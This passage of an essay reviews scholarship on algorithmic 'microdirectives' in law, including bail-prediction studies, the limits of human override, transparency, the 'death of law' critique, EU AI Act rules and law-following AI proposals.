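They contrast this with predictions of fact, where courts already accept whatever is more likely than not. If a blurred photograph shows an 80 per cent chance that a speeding car belonged to a certain driver, the court should treat it as that driver's car, because a true answer exists and this approach makes the fewest mistakes. Someone drawing balls from an urn with 80 black and 20 white will be right 80 times in 100 by always guessing black, but only about 68 times by guessing black 80 per cent of the time. When 80 per cent of judges would call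 a worker an employee, there is no true answer of this kind to guess, and the other 20 per cent may just read a vague law differently.

One could reply that this disagreement is itself the defect, as Niblett's early research on inconsistent judges suggested, and that following the majority cures it. But claims with a 49 and a 51 per cent chance of success now settle for similar amounts, whereas under the machine the first would be worth nothing and the second its full amount. If two reputable models put the same claim on opposite sides of 50 per cent, the parties would fight over which model the court should use.

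A compromise is to let the machine decide only easy cases, such as those with less than a 5 per cent or more than a 95 per cent chance of liability. This would disturb settlements much less. But it would also save less time, and courts with long backlogs would be tempted to widen the bands until the cliff returned. In Ontario, for example, nearly 15 per cent of civil cases take more than two years to resolve.

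Prediction may do more good before a case reaches a judge. According to Stiglitz, a 2025 working paper by Niblett and Benjamin Minhao Chen links predictions to the beliefs that lead people to settle. But in *A.I. and the Nature of Disagreement* (2024), Niblett and Yoon argue that the benefit depends on what the parties disagree about. A prediction is useful if the parties agree on the facts and one of them has misjudged how settled law applies. It is less useful if they disagree about what happened, since the evidence may be private, or about which legal rule should govern the case.

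### Predicting consequences in bail decisions

It is clearer how a machine could improve on judges' bail decisions, because the law has a goal that researchers can measure. A judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial, weighing the burden of jail against the risk that the defendant will flee or, in many places, commit another crime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict risk from each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, without using race.

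They then simulated what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. With the same number of people in jail, crime by released defendants would have fallen by up to 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to return to court, since New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. The algorithm could also reduce racial disparities while keeping most of these gains. Casey and Niblett take this as a sign that judges relied on factors, some of them discriminatory, that were unrelated to the stated goal.

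Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, and that the court assigns cases more or less at random, so both see similar people. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 releases, have the algorithm choose the ten riskiest to jail, and count the crimes committed by the other 80. They can then compare that number with the crimes committed by the 80 people the strict judge released, using only observed outcomes.

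This method can estimate the effects of jailing more people than the lenient judge did. It doesn't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jailed, and the simulated cut in detention depends partly on such releases. The researchers had to assume that those defendants would behave much like released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed them because of something missing from the records, such as a threat made in the courtroom, the simulation is too optimistic.

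Judges may also have had other aims. If a judge releases a risky defendant because three children depend on her, that is a mistake by the algorithm's standard, though the public might disagree. And when an algorithm learns from arrests, its estimates of risk depend partly on where the police patrol. Casey and Niblett add that an algorithm that decided every case would remove the differences between judges that made the study possible. To keep learning, it might have to release some defendants at random.

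Later studies of real judges who received risk scores found less encouraging results than the simulation. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that a Kentucky law requiring judges to consider the scores raised the release rate only slightly, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Casey and Niblett cite this work as a warning that judges who are free to ignore an algorithm can make existing biases worse.

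## What do microdirectives imply for AI governance and the rule of law?

If judges sometimes make biases worse by departing from an algorithm's advice, lawmakers could require them to follow it. But then nobody could correct the algorithm when it was wrong. Casey and Niblett discussed this problem in 2019, along with how much the public needs to know about a machine's reasoning and who should run the system.

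### When people should overrule the machine

A machine can inform an official, recommend a decision, or issue a directive that takes effect automatically. Casey and Niblett would keep human override to a minimum where the government needs to commit itself in advance, or where the machine is meant to remove human bias. They accept that people should step in when a mistake is obvious, as when an image-recognition program mislabels a picture. But some directives will look wrong only because the machine has detected a real pattern that people hadn't noticed, and an official who overrides those loses the benefit of using the machine.

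Suppose a machine decides 1,000 permit applications and gets 50 wrong, and officials then reverse 100 of its decisions. If 30 of those 100 were mistakes, the officials have fixed 30 errors and created 70, so the total rises from 50 to 90. Overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of the reversed decisions were wrong. When the machine errs just 5 per cent of the time, officials need to be very good at spotting its mistakes for their overrides to help.

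Some mistakes matter far more than others, though. No legislature can foresee every emergency. If nobody could override the directive, someone who sped to hospital with a dying passenger would be guilty, whereas a judge applying "drive reasonably" can excuse them. Lawmakers could compromise by letting officials excuse people but never penalize them, which would keep most of the protection against a vindictive government. It wouldn't remove bias, because officials might excuse some groups more readily than others.

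### What the public needs to know

Casey and Niblett call it misdirected to oppose government use of algorithms because nobody can follow their reasoning, as many critics do. They argue that the human brain is even more of a black box than a machine-learning model, and that a judge's written opinion may just justify a decision the judge reached on other grounds. They would rather examine what objective people gave the machine, how they chose that objective, designed the program and selected the data, and how well the system performed in audits. For a self-driving speed limit, the government would publish the value it put on an hour of travel, the source of its crash records, and the number of crashes since the system began, all of which voters could judge without understanding a neural network.

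Auditing is a good way to judge a system as a whole, but it does less for one person with a grievance. If an audit shows that the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, a restaurant owner who has lost a licence still can't tell whether that decision was wrong. A reason such as "you failed the fire inspection in March" gives the owner something to dispute, since the inspector may have visited the wrong address. Stated reasons are useful even when they aren't the judge's real ones, because a higher court can examine them and reverse the decision if they are bad.

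Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, distinguishes two benefits of predictable law. It lets people plan, and it restrains the government if people can understand the law and demand reasons for it. The "legal singularity" is an imagined future in which software answers every legal question with certainty. Weber argues that it would help people plan but weaken the restraint on government, because people would have no way to argue about the reasons for the state's actions, even though they could predict those actions exactly.

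Even the disclosure that Casey and Niblett want could be hard to get. The law professor Jonathon Penney and Bruce Schneier describe a similar problem with breathalysers in their essay on Schneier on Security. American courts have found serious flaws in the devices and their software, yet manufacturers often refuse to show defendants the source code, and the few courts that ordered disclosure usually did so after years of costly litigation. A company whose model covered a whole area of law would have much more to protect than the maker of a device that measures one chemical.

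### Who should run the system

Casey and Niblett distrust private providers for several reasons. A company might favour repeat clients, or hide how it gets its results to keep out competitors. Anyone who saw the code or the data early could exploit them. A provider might also pursue only part of the law's objective, as when copyright owners build software that catches infringement well but does little to protect lawful uses. Casey and Niblett conclude that the law should either use government providers or regulate private ones, and should do so early, because personalized law is likely to be widespread before legislatures respond.

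For contracts, Casey and Niblett expect arbitration services, insurers, and platforms such as Uber and Airbnb to come to fill this role. They also foresee a market for outside companies that write or certify the software. Two large businesses could choose a certifier together, but a consumer would usually have to accept the seller's choice.

A public provider has conflicts of interest even without shareholders. The government that sets a driver's speed limit may also collect the fine. Governments can also exempt themselves from oversight. Law360's *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says* covers Bill 194, which set accountability requirements for public bodies' use of AI. The Law Commission of Ontario warned that, without an amendment, police and courts could adopt facial recognition or automated bail and sentencing assessments without having to meet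 those requirements. A public provider therefore needs an outside auditor as much as a private one does.

### Would microdirectives be the death of law?

In *The Death of Law?* (2021), Timothy Endicott, a legal philosopher at Oxford, and Karen Yeung, who studies law and technology at Birmingham, assume for the sake of argument that the machines work. They conclude that unrestrained use of microdirectives would still destroy the rule of law, so better audits and honest providers would not answer their objection.

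Endicott and Yeung defend general rules as a guard against arbitrary government, meaning government that ignores the reasons that ought to guide it. An official who applies a general rule can point to something other than personal will, and citizens can hold the official to the rule. General rules also have arbitrary effects, because a single blood alcohol limit will be too strict for some drivers and too lax for others. Endicott and Yeung think this poor fit is worth accepting for a government that has to justify itself.

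Microdirectives would fix the poor fit of general rules by doing away with them. Each person would receive particular instructions, much as an employee does from a manager. Endicott and Yeung call this "technological management" and see it as a replacement for law, not a better kind of law. They write that "It would be the death of law" if rules and standards died out, as Casey and Niblett predict.

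Endicott and Yeung believe people would lose some of their capacity to arrange their own lives. Their main example is a proposal by the law professors Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz for people who die without a will. Software would use a dead person's data to infer who they would have wanted as heirs, and the law would divide the property accordingly. Endicott and Yeung object that a will matters because it is something a person does, not because it is evidence of what the person would like. If a machine correctly predicted that you would enjoy giving your uncle a present, and sent one, he would have nothing to thank you for. By the proposal's logic, the state could register two people as married because a model predicted that they would be happy together.

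The state would also lose its ability to act for reasons and answer for what it does. Suppose an overloaded tribunal can hand its simple cases either to newly qualified lawyers or to a program that predicts the tribunal's own decisions perfectly. The new lawyers will sometimes decide differently from their seniors. Endicott and Yeung still prefer the lawyers, because the lawyers would listen to each side's arguments and decide on the basis of reasons. Engineers might be able to explain how the program produced its output, but that wouldn't explain why the losing party deserved to lose.

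Endicott and Yeung would accept some personalization, such as driving tests marked by a machine, drink-driving limits that depend on how impaired each driver is, and smart traffic lights. They would not accept a personalized voting age, even if software could measure maturity accurately, because a single age expresses the community's refusal to rank its members' judgment. They draw the line at decisions that somebody ought to take responsibility for, and they admit they can't list every case on either side.

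The line is hard to draw even in their easiest example. They think which lane gets a green light raises no question of justice. But a system that keeps commuters moving may make people in the neighbourhood wait longer to cross the road, and how to share the delay is a political question.

The argument about wills and marriage also has limited force against a self-driving speed limit, since drivers already have a legal duty not to go too fast and the machine only changes what that duty requires. The argument about the state is stronger, but how strong depends on where the directives come from. A legislature that votes on how to weigh travel time against deaths has made a decision it can defend, arguably more openly than a legislature that enacts "drive reasonably". Under judicial replication, by contrast, nobody has to decide what the law should require, because the machine only continues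 the pattern of past court decisions.

Casey and Niblett don't appear to have published a direct reply. As Endicott and Yeung note, Casey and Niblett presented their 2017 paper as a prediction, not a recommendation. Their closest answer is a test they proposed in 2019. They would compare the machine with human judges and with blunt rules, and would not reject it for being imperfect if it did better than both. Niblett made the case for machines to a general audience in a TEDx talk in March 2019.

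The comparison with human judges is a fair response to complaints about error and bias, since judges make mistakes too, but it doesn't answer objections that apply even if the machine is accurate. It also requires agreement on what "better" means, as Casey and Niblett acknowledge. In *Self-Driving Laws*, a talk named after their 2016 paper, the legal scholar Katie Szilagyi complained that scholars who expect machines to outperform people haven't asked what good performance is, or what ideals people value in a legal system.

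### How automation could change the meaning of "reasonable"

The wording of the law could also stay the same while its meaning changed. American juries judge negligence by comparing a person's conduct with that of a reasonably prudent person, a test that Sheppard (2021) examines in *The Reasonableness Machine*. Lawyers disagree about what "reasonably prudent" means. Some think it refers to what people do on average. Others follow a formula from the judge Learned Hand, under which people must take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Under this formula, a shop must install a $100 handrail to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a $20,000 injury, since the expected harm is $200. Others look to a community's conventions or to morality.

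Averages are easier to program than morality, so Sheppard expects supporters of automation to be drawn to formulaic readings of "reasonable" that few lawyers now hold. If most drivers on a road glanced at their phones, a machine that equated "reasonable" with "average" would have to classify that as reasonable.

Sheppard thinks that better technology will eventually make the mainstream readings practical as well. Language models, which can work with vague moral terms, may already have weakened the temptation. But jurors take part in government when they decide what counts as reasonable, and replacing them with a machine would end that, however good the machine became. Casey and Niblett treat the law's vagueness as a burden on drivers, yet it also gives jurors something to deliberate about.

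### Surveillance and physical restraint

The tracking that makes a personal speed limit possible would also show whether the driver obeyed it. In the future that Penney and Schneier fear, the system detects every ignored directive and prosecutors use the record as evidence. Parts of such a system already exist. Speed-camera tickets go to the car's owner, who is presumed guilty unless they name another driver, and shops in several countries use facial recognition to identify shoplifters.

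Penney's research suggests that personal legal threats from an authority make people less willing to speak or act freely. Most diners are comfortable posting a harsh restaurant review despite a general law against defamation, but a message from the police about what they may write would probably silence many of them, even if it allowed every criticism they had in mind. Penney and Schneier would extend proposed bans on facial recognition to other technology used for invasive automated enforcement, and would require legal AI systems to be explainable. They would limit personalized enforcement to areas such as routine administration, where it doesn't threaten fundamental rights.

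Casey and Niblett themselves have warned that directives could become physical restraints. A car can display a limit of 58 miles an hour on the dashboard, or it can prevent the driver from exceeding it. With the second kind of car, the driver with the dying passenger couldn't break the law and explain later. No one could break it in protest, or to bring a case that might persuade a court to change it. Endicott and Yeung's worry about people's capacity to run their own lives applies much more strongly to a car that enforces the limit than to one that only displays it.

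Some microdirectives need less monitoring. A company that asks the government whether it may go ahead with a merger reveals only what it chooses to submit. Niblett's most practical advice to governments includes answering such questions.

### Using AI to regulate people

In a paper for a 2016 machine-learning conference, Alarie, Niblett and Yoon asked how machine learning could improve the regulation of people, according to Slaw's *Machines Regulating Humans* (2017). Most legal scholars who write about AI ask instead how the law should control it.

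Niblett turned this into advice in *Regulatory Reform in Ontario*, a 2018 report for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank. Regulators could start by using data they already had to predict which businesses to investigate and which cases they would win in court. Later, they could replace vague guidelines with quick, individual rulings given to businesses before they invest. Niblett listed data quality, due process, transparency and privacy among the possible obstacles, and noted that uncertainty can have benefits.

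The advance rulings are the most attractive part, because they help people comply and businesses can ask for them voluntarily. The predictions are riskier. As with bail, a regulator would need to make some choices at random, or it would learn nothing about the businesses its inspectors never visit. Niblett also advised regulators to spend money only on cases they were likely to win. That avoids waste, but companies could learn which doubtful practices were safe from prosecution.

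The European Union has written detailed rules for governments that use AI in this way. Since 2018 its data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person, although a country can authorize them if it adds safeguards. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and those that help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits. Someone must be able to disregard or reverse the output of such a system, and people significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it. Under the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027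 at the latest.

European law thus relies heavily on human override, which Casey and Niblett would often restrict, and on explanations to individuals, which they consider less important than audits. It also depends on a distinction that the Toronto law professor Abdi Aidid drew in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Automated decision-making in courts of law*, between tools that help judges decide and tools that decide by themselves. The two kinds of tool can be hard to tell apart in practice, because an official who formally makes 200 decisions a day may be approving recommendations without thinking about them.

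### Using law to govern AI

Niblett has written less about how the law should control technology companies, and that work is mostly about competition policy. In 2021 Niblett and the law professor D. Daniel Sokol argued that Canada didn't need sweeping changes to its competition law to handle Big Tech, and in 2023 Niblett called for stronger enforcement of the existing statute rather than a dramatic overhaul. These papers concern market power, not the safety of AI systems.

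Other scholars want AI systems themselves to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, to refuse to break important laws even when that person tells them to. They fear "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they would commit crimes a human employee might refuse to commit. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Noam Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and colleagues propose a broader programme. They want AI systems to comply with the law, but would also use lawyers' methods of interpretation to guide how the systems reason, and legal concepts to address problems of trust and cooperation.

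The link to microdirectives is an inference that appears in neither paper. An AI agent that must obey the law has to work out what the law requires in its exact situation before it acts, and a microdirective is supposed to supply that answer. Some of the difficulties shrink when the recipient is software. An agent can read a catalogue of commands that no driver could, and a stern message from the police won't frighten it out of activities such as writing a restaurant review.

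But the agent works for a person, and when it refuses an instruction it restrains that person, much as a car that won't exceed the speed limit restrains its driver. Somebody also has to decide how the agent should interpret a vague law. If each developer trained its agents on its own understanding of "reasonable care", a few companies would decide what the standard meant in millions of transactions before any court had heard a case.
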